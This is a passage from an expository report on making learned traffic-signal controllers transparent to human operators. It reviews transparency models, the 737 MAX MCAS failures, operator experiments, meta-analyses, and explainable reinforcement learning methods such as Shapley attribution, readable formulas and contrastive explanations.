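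Now suppose the northern detector is faulty and the road is empty. Every line in the table could stay the same. The operator again needs a camera to check the count, and the reasons show which one to open. The forecast is more useful because it will prove false. Twenty seconds later, no cars will have crossed the stop line, and the operator can see this if something other than the faulty detector is counting cars.

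An expert may need little explanation to judge an AI controller, as a case from air traffic control shows. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched AI agents manage a simulated sector on a display that marked the aircraft each agent considered relevant. One agent was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one. The difference in speed was 12 knots, which one participant called "basically nothing", and the controllers judged the agent too cautious. They commented while watching, so the sessions show that such a diagnosis is possible, but not that it leads to better interventions. A traffic signal display could similarly highlight the approach for which the AI controller is holding the green.

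The controller's reasons can also show an operator that it lacks relevant information. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later paper by the model's developers, describes a planning system that lists the constraints behind its plan, so that an operator with other information can tell it to ignore one. If the long green was meant to clear traffic from a football match, an operator who knew the match had been called off could cancel the long green.

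When a bridge is closed, the detectors and the camera agree, but diverted drivers keep arriving after the time when the controller predicted the road would be clear. One wrong forecast means little, but if the detectors are working, several errors in the same direction suggest that the controller was not trained for this kind of traffic. The display should therefore show recent forecasts beside the actual results. The uncertainty range might also widen, but an operator shouldn't count on it. The National Academies committee warns that some AI systems can't detect when they are near their limits, and such a system could show a narrow range even for traffic that was absent from its training.

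Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to raise trust. An operator who sees three forecasts fail should trust the controller less, and a display that has this effect is working as intended.

### Objections to the three levels

Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on this model and concluded that it was too early to call the model verified or validated. Their first criticism is that designers built the levels inconsistently. The same kind of information appeared at different levels, sometimes within one display, and displays from the laboratory that invented the model differed from each other.

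The levels overlap in the original description, where Chen and colleagues list a system's history of past performance under both level 2 and level 3. On a later display for a robot that carries soldiers' supplies, the version limited to level 1 showed the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning, which seems to be a reason and so to belong in level 2. The count of eight vehicles in the traffic example also fits two levels, because it is both part of the controller's state and its reason for holding the green. If two research teams sort such items differently, "adding level 2 helped" means something different in each experiment.

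The other complaint is that adding levels of transparency only sometimes improved performance as the model predicts, and that the few effects on situation awareness were weak. Nearly all the research on seeing-into transparency also came from military command and control, a setting quite different from a traffic control room.

The developers' 2018 paper partly answers this criticism. It describes the levels as independent kinds of information, so performance needn't rise as each one is added. The 2014 report had suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. However, none of the three research programmes in the 2018 paper tested that combination. When they tested projections, they added them to reasons, so their results don't show how useful projections are without reasons.

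The developers also discuss an experiment in which giving a reason for rerouting a convoy helped, but also showing how old the information was removed the benefit. They suggest that the extra detail was ambiguous. They may well be right, but if good results count as support for the model and bad results are attributed to an unclear display, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the model.

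Later work has not settled whether transparency helps operators. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that it does, but the study added reasons and projections together and treated the system's confidence as a separate subject. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) still calls the validation of such models inconclusive.

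The levels are more useful as a checklist than as a theory. A designer who asks whether the screen shows the controller's goal, reasons and forecast will notice what is missing, even if people disagree about where level 2 ends.

### Software that pilots were not meant to notice

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, placed further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. Boeing wanted the aircraft to fly like the older models, so it added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down without telling the pilots. Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. Skraaning and colleagues treat MCAS as a deliberate seeing-through design.

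In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft whose angle of attack was normal. The crews fought the system without being able to see that it had activated, and both aircraft crashed, killing 189 and 157 people (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*). Investigators later worked out what the software had done, so its behavior was traceable, but it had not been comprehensible to the pilots.

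Boeing had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure. The crews' confusion began before MCAS activated, so one more warning might not have cleared it up or prevented the two crashes.

Skraaning and colleagues accept that designers can sometimes hide automation. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little reason to show drivers how it works. They also wonder whether a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had required several sensors to agree. Hiding a function is reasonable only if the operator will never have to correct it, and that depends partly on what happens when an input fails.

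Traffic software could have a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose a controller replaces a failed detector's readings with the average for that hour. This works well on ordinary days, when the operator doesn't need to know about the substitution, but if a bridge closure changes traffic, the operator would see a believable queue that isn't there. Labeling the number "estimated" would be enough to prevent this mistake.

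### When more disclosure does not help

The screen need not show everything. The text in the table is about 70 words long. Sixty junctions make 720 decisions a minute, so showing that much text for each decision would produce about 50,000 words a minute, enough to occupy about 200 people reading at an ordinary speed. Skraaning and colleagues expect that a radical seeing-into design would almost certainly overload operators. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites earlier findings that extra detail about an AI agent's steps can also make its behaviour harder to understand.

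If the text appeared only when the alert from the earlier example fired, about once every four minutes, an operator could read it in under 20 seconds. But operators would then look only at what triggered the alert, and a fault that didn't trigger it would go unexplained. A log can hold every reading and every decision, because nobody has to read it until something goes wrong, but the screen should show less.

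Even with unlimited time to read the screen, an operator could still miss a wrong objective. Suppose one of the five vehicles waiting on the east–west road is a bus, and that a bus carries 30 people and a car 1.5, as before. Holding the green saves 12 people 40 seconds each, or 480 person-seconds, but delays 36 people by 20 seconds each, or 720 person-seconds. For a city that counts passengers, the controller has made the wrong choice, even though it is working as designed and everything on the screen is true.

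The first line gives the goal, "least total vehicle waiting", and an operator who knows the city's bus policy might object to it. But that line is the same at every green, so it can't show which greens do harm. Adding the Q-values or the network's weights wouldn't help either, because the controller computes them from vehicle counts, and they would be identical if the bus were a car.

The operator is missing a fact about the street that the controller never uses. Gaube and colleagues allow for such facts by listing measures of the risks under supervision, along with explainability, among the possible prerequisites for effective oversight. Mussi and colleagues recommend *ecological interface design*, in which the display shows the limits and possibilities of the work, whether a person or a machine is in control. At this junction, the display might show how much road is left before the east–west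 queue blocks the junction behind, and that one of the five vehicles is a bus running six minutes late.

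## Experiments on how much transparency helps operators

A display that shows a late bus and how much road is left before a queue blocks the next junction should help an operator, but it is also one more thing to look at while the queue grows. Researchers test such displays by giving people the same task with more or less information about the automation and comparing their performance. The participants are usually students, and the tasks are usually military. The most realistic experiments used simulated nuclear control rooms and professional crews.

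### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. In two of them, the automation managed individual components. It included interlocks, which block unsafe actions, and controllers that hold one piece of equipment at a set value. The more transparent displays showed this activity next to the component it affected, and extra screens gave details of individual controllers and programs. In one experiment, the crews also received verbal messages about what the automation was doing.

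In the remaining experiment, software carried out whole procedures to start the plant from cold, while the crew watched and stepped in if something interrupted the sequence. With the basic displays, the crew had to work out the state of the plant from its process readings. The transparent version added two screens showing the software's current step, alerts, upcoming actions and a history of its past actions.

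*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports the direction of each result but not its size.

| Measure | Automation of single components | Automation of whole procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Response to system upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Deviations detected | More | Fewer |
| Checks of system information | More | Fewer |
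| Goals achieved | More | No difference |
| Perceived workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in one experiment, unchanged in the other | No difference |

In the component experiments, transparency gave better results on nearly every measure. Crews reported better situation awareness when messages included why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. This is worth copying in traffic control rooms, where an alert could read "north detector lost: cable cut at roadworks" instead of just "north detector lost".

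The start-up experiment is harder to explain. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators couldn't follow the plant and the software at the same time, and that the separate screens drew their attention. Skraaning and colleagues also cite this research as evidence that transparent displays can overload operators and distract them from their main task. Both explanations are plausible, but the software also did more in this experiment than in the others, the crew did less, and the information was in a different place. The component displays also included some separate screens, so separation alone is probably not the cause.

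City controllers include both kinds. A label beside a junction on the operator's map, such as "green extended: 4 cars approaching", describes automation of a single component. A controller that runs sixty junctions as one network is more like the start-up software, because the reason for a decision may lie elsewhere in the network. It might hold a side street on red for two cycles to keep traffic off a full bridge half a kilometre away. A label at the side street could give that reason, but the operator would have to look at the bridge to check it, and at several other junctions to judge whether the plan makes sense.

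Checking extra information about the controller takes time. Suppose an operator monitors sixty junctions and spends ten seconds on the camera view of each, so a full round takes ten minutes. Spending ten more seconds per junction on a separate screen would double the round to twenty minutes, and a fault that lasts fifteen minutes could then start and finish unseen. A supplier who has shown that a display helps at one junction therefore can't assume that it helps across a network. Skraaning and Jamieson give much the same warning about software that takes over procedures.

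### Why the reviews disagree

Reviewers have tried several times to combine the results of other experiments. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) looked at five early studies. People generally did better when they could see an automated system's reasoning, but in two of the studies, still more information made them do worse. Only one study measured situation awareness, which improved when the display showed reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed uncertainty. The results for trust conflicted. In one study, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, and in another it rose with reasons but not with uncertainty.

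Van de Merwe and colleagues started from 1,575 articles and kept 17 experimental studies, nine of them military, with between 10 and 176 participants each. They sorted the studies by what people had to do:

- In six studies, people accepted or rejected the automation's proposals. Transparency generally helped them accept good proposals and reject bad ones, without adding to their workload. Its effect on speed was mixed.
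- In five, people supervised the automation and stepped in when necessary. The results leaned towards a benefit.
- In six, people only watched. The results showed no clear pattern, and the studies hardly measured performance because the participants had nothing to do.

A traffic operator who supervises a running controller belongs with the second group, for which the evidence is limited. The favourable results for this group come from the nuclear component experiments and two drone studies. In the drone studies, the aircraft displayed their past, present and projected paths and gave messages about the help they needed, such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path." People who received this information had better situation awareness and a lower workload. But in the nuclear start-up experiment and a study of a robot on a track, workload rose and performance did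 not improve.

Van de Merwe and colleagues could only count the directions of effects, because some of the studies reported very few statistics. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) went further in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* by pooling the sizes of the effects. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites them among the reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation, without longer decision times or higher perceived workload. By contrast, Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, mentioned earlier, pooled ten studies and did not find an average improvement in task performance.

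"Cannot conclude that it helps" is a weaker statement than "it doesn't help", and some invented numbers show the gap between them. Suppose ten studies find an average benefit of 0.25 standard deviations. Each study has a sampling error of 0.2, and the true benefit varies between displays with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of the average is then

√((0.2² + 0.4²) / 10) ≈ 0.14

and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.53. It includes zero, so a careful analyst would report no proven benefit. Yet under the same assumptions, nearly three displays in four help and the rest do harm. A city that is buying one particular display should worry more about that spread than about the average.

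The reviewers may disagree partly because they counted different outcomes. Accurate use of automation means accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, but task performance can include much else. In one study in van de Merwe's review, people monitored a robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers while also watching the surroundings for threats. Seeing more of the robot's reasoning did little to help them spot targets accurately, and there is no obvious reason why it should have. If a meta-analysis pools results like that with results on accepting proposals, the average benefit shrinks.

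Results can also depend on how situation awareness is measured. In one study in the review, transparency improved people's scores on a test of what they knew, but not their ratings of their own awareness on a questionnaire. Van de Merwe and colleagues think the questionnaire may measure people's confidence in their awareness rather than awareness itself. The crews in the nuclear component experiments filled in the same questionnaire, so "better" in the table above refers to their own opinion of how well they understood the plant.

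Some experiments also changed more than the display. *Deciphering automation transparency* points out that earlier work paired extra information with a recommended decision, which could itself push people towards agreeing. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment that revealed a robot's beliefs to its user but also changed how the robot learned. According to the paper, it is still unclear whether richer information improves trust when the automation stays the same.

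The effect of transparency also varies between people. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), transparency improved accuracy only for participants who scored higher on a measure of attention. Two laboratories could therefore run the same experiment and get different averages because they recruited different people.

### More agreement, but no more errors caught

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports the clearest figures, from an experiment with 131 undergraduates. In each of 200 missions, students had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Each factor had a percentage weight, and conditions such as rain could change the scores. An automated aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. The students knew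 it could make mistakes.

Each student did half the missions with a sparse display and half with a fuller one. The sparse display showed only how heavily the Recommender weighted each capability. The fuller display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated higher on each capability, and a bar graph of how it had adjusted the scores for weather and other factors. About half the students also saw a label describing the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident.

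The table gives the effect of the fuller display as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Students without confidence labels | Students with confidence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting correct advice | 0.70 higher | 0.57 higher |
| Rejecting wrong advice | No effect | No effect |
| Telling correct advice from wrong (d′) | 0.39 better | 0.32 better |
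| Tendency to agree | 0.63 stronger | 0.45 stronger |
| Speed of correct decisions | 0.42 faster | No significant difference |
| Perceived workload | 0.16 lower | 0.20 lower |
| Trust rating | 0.34 higher | No significant difference |

The second and third rows show that the students told good advice from bad more accurately but didn't reject any more of the bad. Both can be true because, by the formula given earlier, d′ rises when hits increase and false alarms stay the same. Here a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice. Suppose that in 100 missions a student accepts 60 of the 75 correct proposals with the sparse display and 66 with the fuller one, and accepts 9 of the 25 wrong ones with either. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern in the experiment. The value of d′ rises from 1.20 to 1.53.

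This is disappointing because the fuller display contained evidence of the mistakes. For example, if the Recommender had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph. Such errors turned up in every mission with wrong advice and in only 10 per cent of those with correct advice. A student who rejected the advice after every such error would have been right to do so about 77 per cent of the time (25 out of 32.5). Evidently many students didn't compare the graph with the map, or didn't act on what they saw, so a display can look different when the automation is wrong and still not change what people do.

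*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that two earlier studies of the same kind of task also found a stronger tendency to agree. In a third, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, people rejected fewer of the wrong proposals when the automation was more transparent. Professionals may be susceptible too. In one of the studies in van de Merwe's review, airline pilots acting as ground operators checked proposed diversion plans less when the software that proposed them was more transparent. Checking less saves time when the plan is good, which is probably most of the time.

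More agreement with the controller has some value in a city, because needless overrides do some harm. In the earlier traffic example, with 90 real and 495 false alerts, suppose an operator with a sparse display overrides the controller at 40 per cent of the false alerts. If a fuller display cuts this to 30 per cent, it saves about 500 vehicle-hours, at 10 for each needless override. But if the operator misses 40 per cent of the real faults with either display, the city still loses 1,440 vehicle-hours to the 36 missed faults, at 40 each. A fuller display could therefore help a city a lot if its operators keep switching off a good controller, but it may not help them catch the controller's mistakes.

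### Confidence labels, time pressure and a choice of detail

The students used the confidence labels, agreeing less often when the Recommender was only "somewhat" confident. As a result, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice, and overall they did no better than students without labels.

The intervention threshold may explain this result. The students had learned that "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent, so advice with that label had a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally harmful, it is better to reject advice only when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong. Students going by the label alone therefore did best to accept the advice, and the label could help only by prompting them to check more closely. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter with pilots dealing with ice on their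 aircraft, low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so rejecting it was the better choice. The pilots who saw confidence information were less prone to automation bias, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was correct.

The traffic operator whose threshold is 0.20 would have ample reason to override at a 40 per cent chance of a fault. So a confidence label may help control-room operators more than it helped the students, provided the controller's confidence falls when a fault is more likely. The experiment guaranteed this, but no one can guarantee it for a learned controller after a bridge closure.

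Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence estimates, in a simplified simulation of avoiding collisions at sea. However, people followed the aid's advice more often and did better when the instructions they read before the task explained which features of the situation the aid used. This kind of transparency takes up no room on the screen. A city could provide it in training, for instance by telling operators that the controller counts vehicles but not the people in them. Following advice more often improves performance only if the advice is better than people's own decisions, which was true on average for the aid in this study.

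People in the study followed the aid less on harder problems, where it was less reliable and they trusted it less. If this holds for traffic, operators could be quickest to abandon a controller on the most complicated mornings, when a fixed-time plan might perform even worse than the controller.

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision in a similar vehicle task. The shorter limit made them less accurate and raised their workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy but did not make up for the lost time. An operator who has time to read the reasons between alerts on an ordinary day may not have it after a power failure that takes out dozens of signals, so the display could be least useful when the decisions matter most.

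Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people who chose their own level of transparency were no more accurate than people given a fixed level. This fits the earlier interviews with air traffic controllers, since people who already agree with a system see little reason to ask for more detail.

### From laboratories to a city control room

None of the 17 studies in van de Merwe's review concerns traffic signals, and the newer experiments are about drones and ships. Any conclusion about traffic operators is therefore an inference from studies of other jobs, and its reliability depends on what those jobs have in common with traffic control.

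Most of the participants were not experts. Van de Merwe and colleagues count 12 studies with students or members of the public and only four with people who knew the work. Two of those four used ordinary car drivers, and the other two used nuclear crews and airline pilots. Other research on automation has the same problem. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies in a well-known 2014 meta-analysis of automation included anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise.

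The experiments with professionals are somewhat encouraging, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* concludes that they have generally supported transparency. Its examples include *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, in which van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. The first paper also cites that experiment as a reason for caution about decisions made with little time. But it counts the nuclear experiments as a whole as supporting evidence, although the one that most resembles a network controller had the opposite result.

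Expertise could help or hinder an operator's judgment of the controller. An experienced traffic operator knows what the ring road looks like at ten past eight and may notice a strange plan without any explanation. But the same operator may have learned over several quiet months that the controller is nearly always right, and so may check its plans less carefully.

That second possibility bears on how often the automation fails, which is the largest difference between the laboratory and the control room. The students received 50 wrong recommendations in about two hours and learned after every mission whether the advice had been correct. If each junction had a fault in 1 per cent of quarter-hours, an operator overseeing sixty junctions would take about 21 hours to encounter 50 faults. Those faults would be mixed in with 4,950 fault-free quarter-hours, and nobody would tell the operator afterwards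 which were which.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2023), Gegoff and colleagues found in an experiment that transparency helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable aid, but not from a highly reliable one. They suspected that people with the highly reliable aid didn't study the display closely enough. A city would presumably refuse to install a controller that was wrong a quarter of the time, as the less reliable aid was, so the result for the highly reliable aid is the relevant one.

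The laboratory tasks also leave out faults in a controller's objective. The Recommender went wrong by missing a factor or miscalculating its effect, like a controller that isn't working as designed. The percentage weights defined the right answer, so students had no way to discover that the weights themselves were wrong. A controller that delays buses because its objective ignores passengers has that kind of fault, and these results don't show whether transparency would help anyone notice it.

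Railways may be a closer model for road traffic control than reactors or drones. Mussi and colleagues describe control centres where staff reschedule trains after a delay, often within minutes, by changing speeds, routes or platforms. As in a road network, a local change can cause trouble elsewhere. In one arrangement that railway operators are exploring, software makes and carries out the decisions while supervisors review its performance and adjust priorities and delay thresholds. This is very close to the job of a traffic operator overseeing a learned controller. The paper sets out requirements and research questions but does not test how well supervisors do this job.

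The nuclear results are the best guide to where information should go. They support putting it next to the equipment it describes, and van de Merwe and colleagues also advise designers to consider how it fits into the displays people already use. For traffic, that means the junction map and the camera view. The student experiments are better evidence of the information's effects. People will probably accept the controller's good decisions more readily, but it is doubtful that they will stop more bad ones, and a city shouldn't count on that benefit without testing for it.

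Such a test needn't be large. Suppose operators stop half of all faults with the present display and the city wants to know whether a new one raises this to 70 per cent. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, about 90 faults with each display would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Twelve operators who each face eight faults per display would supply 96. At a realistic rate of one fault per 100 junction quarter-hours, a simulated wall of sixty junctions would produce eight faults in 3 hours and 20 minutes, so each operator would spend less than seven hours in the simulator with both displays. The number of faults needed is somewhat higher, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The faults should include a stuck detector, a closed bridge and a plan that holds up buses. The city should also record how often operators override the controller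 when it is right, because a display that made them suspicious of everything would also lead them to stop more faults.

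## Explaining the decisions of a learned traffic-signal controller

In most display experiments, the researchers had designed the automation themselves, so they knew why it acted as it did and could show the reasons on the screen. Nobody knows in the same way why a neural network holds a green light for 50 seconds. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning look for ways to find out. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions, or the whole policy. An operator who has just noticed a long green wants an explanation of that action, while an engineer deciding whether to install the controller needs to understand its policy.

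An explanation is *faithful* if it describes the computation that produced the decision. The explanation in the earlier example named a queue when the network had responded to the time of day, so it would be unfaithful even if the queue was real.

### Sharing a decision among the inputs

Feature attribution divides a decision among the controller's inputs. Suppose a controller scores each phase from two inputs, the length of the queue and the time since that road last had a green, and turns the highest-scoring phase green. The east–west phase has just won with 10 points more than it gets in average traffic. To find out how much each input mattered, software hides the other one by averaging the score over the values the hidden input usually takes. The phase scores 6 points above its average-traffic score when only the queue is known, and 2 points above it when only the time is known. The remaining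 2 points come from the combination of the two inputs.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members, divides those 2 points among the inputs. Each input's share is the average of what it adds when the inputs are revealed one at a time, taken over every possible order.

| Order | Queue adds | Time adds |
|---|---|---|
| Queue first | 6 | 4 |
| Time first | 8 | 2 |
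| Average | 7 | 3 |

For n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of inputs that leaves out i, where |C| is the number of inputs in C and v(C) is the score when only those inputs are known. With two inputs, both weights are ½, so the queue's share is ½ × (6 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 2) = 7.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019) used real traffic data to train a controller for a roundabout with 11 signal phases. They then used SHAP, a technique for estimating Shapley values, to work out how the state of the road detectors affected the phases the controller chose. They concluded that it was possible to extract meaningful explanations from a complex policy.

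The shares can help an operator locate a fault. If an empty street gets a green and 7 of the 10 points come from its queue, the most likely cause is a faulty queue detector.

However, the shares don't show how the inputs work together. Another controller might score 4 with the queue alone, 0 with the time alone and 10 with both. Its shares would also be 7 and 3, although in this controller the time matters only when there is a queue. The shares also don't show the operator whether the queue was really there or what will happen after the light changes. Information that the controller never receives, such as the number of people on a bus, doesn't appear in the list.

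A screen that shows "queue: 7" should also specify what the queue contributed 7 points to. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) distinguish an input's influence on the action, on the reward that actually follows, and on the controller's prediction of that reward. If a detector is stuck, the phantom queue might strongly influence both the action and the prediction, even though serving it would do nothing for traffic.

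The amount of computation also grows very quickly, because the number of sets doubles with each extra input. A controller with 21 inputs, a modest number for a junction, has about 2.1 million sets. Beechey and Şimşek avoid most of this work by training further neural networks to estimate the shares. They prove that the estimates would be exact if the training succeeded perfectly, but in practice an operator would be using one network's approximations to understand another.

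### Controllers that engineers can read

A city could install a rule that people can read, rather than a neural network that needs explaining. In their 2022 review, Chen and colleagues argued that readability matters because the people responsible for signals need to audit and adjust the plans.

*Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (Ault, Hanna and Sharon, 2019) requires each phase's score to be monotonic, so raising any one measurement, such as the number of stopped cars, always moves the score in the same direction. In the paper's worked example, cars have piled up in the eastbound left-turn lane, but westbound traffic keeps the green with a score of 22.53 to eastbound's 19.31. Nearly half the westbound score, 11.04 points, comes from the speed of cars approaching in the westbound left-turn lane.

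An engineer who knows that the eastbound turn lane is short can raise the weight on its queue. That queue contributes 5.32 points, so raising its weight by about 61 per cent would reverse the decision. The engineer needs no attribution software for this, because the score is a sum whose terms explain the decision.

The formula for a real junction was much harder to read. Ault and colleagues simulated a junction in Murray, Utah, that handles more than 50,000 vehicles a day, and their formula for it had 352 adjustable numbers. An engineer could check the direction of each one but could hardly keep their combined effect in mind. The best version that learned while running cut delay by up to 19.4 per cent compared with actuated control. The actuated signal could hold a green for up to 300 seconds, which may have made it easier to beat. In this 2019 study, a deep neural network still performed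 better than the readable formula.

In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) turned neural controllers into decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than six cars are waiting from the north, that leads to an action. Their trees took at most four questions to reach an action, so each had no more than 16 possible endings.

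To train the trees, the software runs the signals with them in a simulator, records the situations that arise, and looks up what the neural network would have done in each. It then trains new trees on those answers, giving more weight to situations where a wrong choice would do the most harm across all the junctions combined. After 100 rounds, it keeps the trees that perform best. The shared weighting seems to shorten queues. In a simulation of Cologne, the average queue was 16.72 with trees trained this way, 22.06 with trees trained using a separate weighting for each junction, and 18.94 with the neural network.

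Liao, Mei and Zhang (2025), in *SymLight*, did without the neural network altogether. Their software builds short formulas, tries them in a simulator, and looks for the one with the shortest average travel time. One result for a road network in Hangzhou was

priority = L × D²

where L is how full the incoming lane is, and D is the share of the junction's vehicles that are in that lane and close enough to get through on one green. The controller adds up the priorities of the movements in each phase and gives the green to the phase with the highest total.

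Both papers compared their results with MPLight, a neural controller from 2020.

| Simulated roads | Measure | Readable controller | MPLight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, first network | Travel time | 90 s | 120 s | 25% less |
| Hangzhou, second network | Travel time | 119 s | 123 s | 3% less |
| Los Angeles | Travel time | 410 s | 578 s | 29% less |
| Cologne, three junctions | Queue length | 16.7 | 18.9 | 12% less |
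| Ingolstadt, seven junctions | Queue length | 19.8 | 23.0 | 14% less |

The largest gaps probably overstate the formulas' advantage. MPLight's results varied widely in Los Angeles and the first Hangzhou network, so a few bad runs may have raised its average. TinyLight, a small neural controller with steadier results, took 103 seconds in the first Hangzhou network, which reduces the gap there to 12 per cent. In Cologne the confidence intervals overlap, and a newer neural controller might do better than one from 2020. Even so, these results are evidence against the assumption that a city must accept longer queues to get a controller its operators can read.

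Short formulas may also cope better with unfamiliar traffic. Liao and colleagues ran controllers trained on the first Hangzhou network on the second, without retraining them. The average travel time under TinyLight was 703 seconds, compared with 121 when it had trained on the second network. Under π-Light, an earlier controller written as a short program, the average was 120 seconds, compared with 119.

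Reading a controller's formula can reveal a fault in its objective before anyone installs it. L × D² contains no term for how long people have waited. Suppose 20 vehicles are at the junction. Six of them (a share of 0.3) are close to the lights on the main road, in a lane that is 40 per cent full. One (a share of 0.05) is on a side street, where it fills 5 per cent of its lane. The main road's priority is 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.036, which is 288 times the side street's priority of 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125. Ten minutes of waiting would not raise the side street's priority. Unless the city adds a maximum red time, that driver gets a green only when the main approach has almost emptied. The driver's delay would barely change an average travel time taken over thousands of vehicles.

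Neither paper tested whether people understand these controllers. Chen, Milani and colleagues judged their trees by performance and by how much computation they needed. An operator in Ingolstadt would have to know seven trees with up to 112 endings in total. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes a way to cut a tree back step by step and measure its performance after each cut. A city could use these measurements to decide how much performance to give up for a tree that fits on one page.

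A readable rule is certain to describe the controller's decisions accurately only if the rule is itself the controller. If a city keeps its neural network and displays the tree to explain the network's decisions, the explanation will sometimes be wrong, because a tree that produces 14 per cent shorter queues than the network must sometimes make different decisions. Even a tree that agreed with the network 95 per cent of the time would misdescribe 864 of a junction's 17,280 decisions a day, and these could well include the unusual ones that an operator most wants explained.

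### Why this phase and not another

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that drove down road A. To explain this, the software compares the trip with another route, finds that the other route would have taken longer, and reports that the vehicle took road A to save time. This is called a *contrastive explanation*. *BXRL* (2026) notes that the same fact has different explanations depending on which alternative it is compared with.

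The explanation for the 50-second green in the earlier example depends on which alternative the operator asks about. If they ask why the green didn't end at the usual 30 seconds, the answer is that eight cars were approaching from the north. If they ask why it didn't continue to the 60-second maximum, the answer is that those cars would be through by 50 seconds. If they ask why pedestrians didn't get a turn, the answer may be that the controller doesn't count pedestrians. Only the last answer reveals a fault in the controller's objective, and operators would never see it on a display that always compares the green with its usual length.

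A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a change in the situation that would have changed the controller's decision. In the example, holding the green saved 40 vehicle-seconds of delay for each approaching car and added 100 vehicle-seconds on the east–west road. The controller would therefore have ended the green on time if no more than two cars had been approaching. This makes the camera check easier, because the operator only needs to see whether there were at least three cars.

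This calculation is easy because the rule is simple. For a neural network, software has to search for a similar traffic situation in which the network would choose another phase. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that such explanations have improved people's understanding in controlled studies, but that researchers have so far applied them only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

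*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* reports a user study in which participants supervised software that steers a ship away from collisions. They generally found contrastive explanations satisfactory, especially those comparing the proposed route with other evasive routes, but they also reported more workload. One participant paid little attention to them in the first scenario because the planned path was clear enough on its own. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times in encounters with several ships. These comments suggest that a traffic-signal display could show contrastive explanations only when the controller departs from its usual behaviour.

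*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which concerns software that acts on explicit beliefs and goals, found that contrastive explanations were significantly shorter than full ones. It also cites an experiment on self-driving vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues. People given contrastive explanations understood the vehicle no better than people given ordinary "why" explanations, but were better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. This ability would help an inquiry more than it would help an operator during the morning rush hour.

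A contrast also depends on a forecast for the option the controller rejected. Nobody can observe how long the eight cars would have waited if the green had ended on time, so that wait has to be calculated.

### SPOT: simulating the alternative

Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, use a traffic simulator for this. They designed their method, SPOT (Sampling Policy Observation Tree), for an operator who receives a learned controller's recommendations and must decide whether to follow them. It works as follows:

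1. Starting from the current state of the junction, SPOT draws 100 actions from the controller's policy. If the policy gives the north–south phase a probability of 0.8, about 80 of the draws will be north–south.
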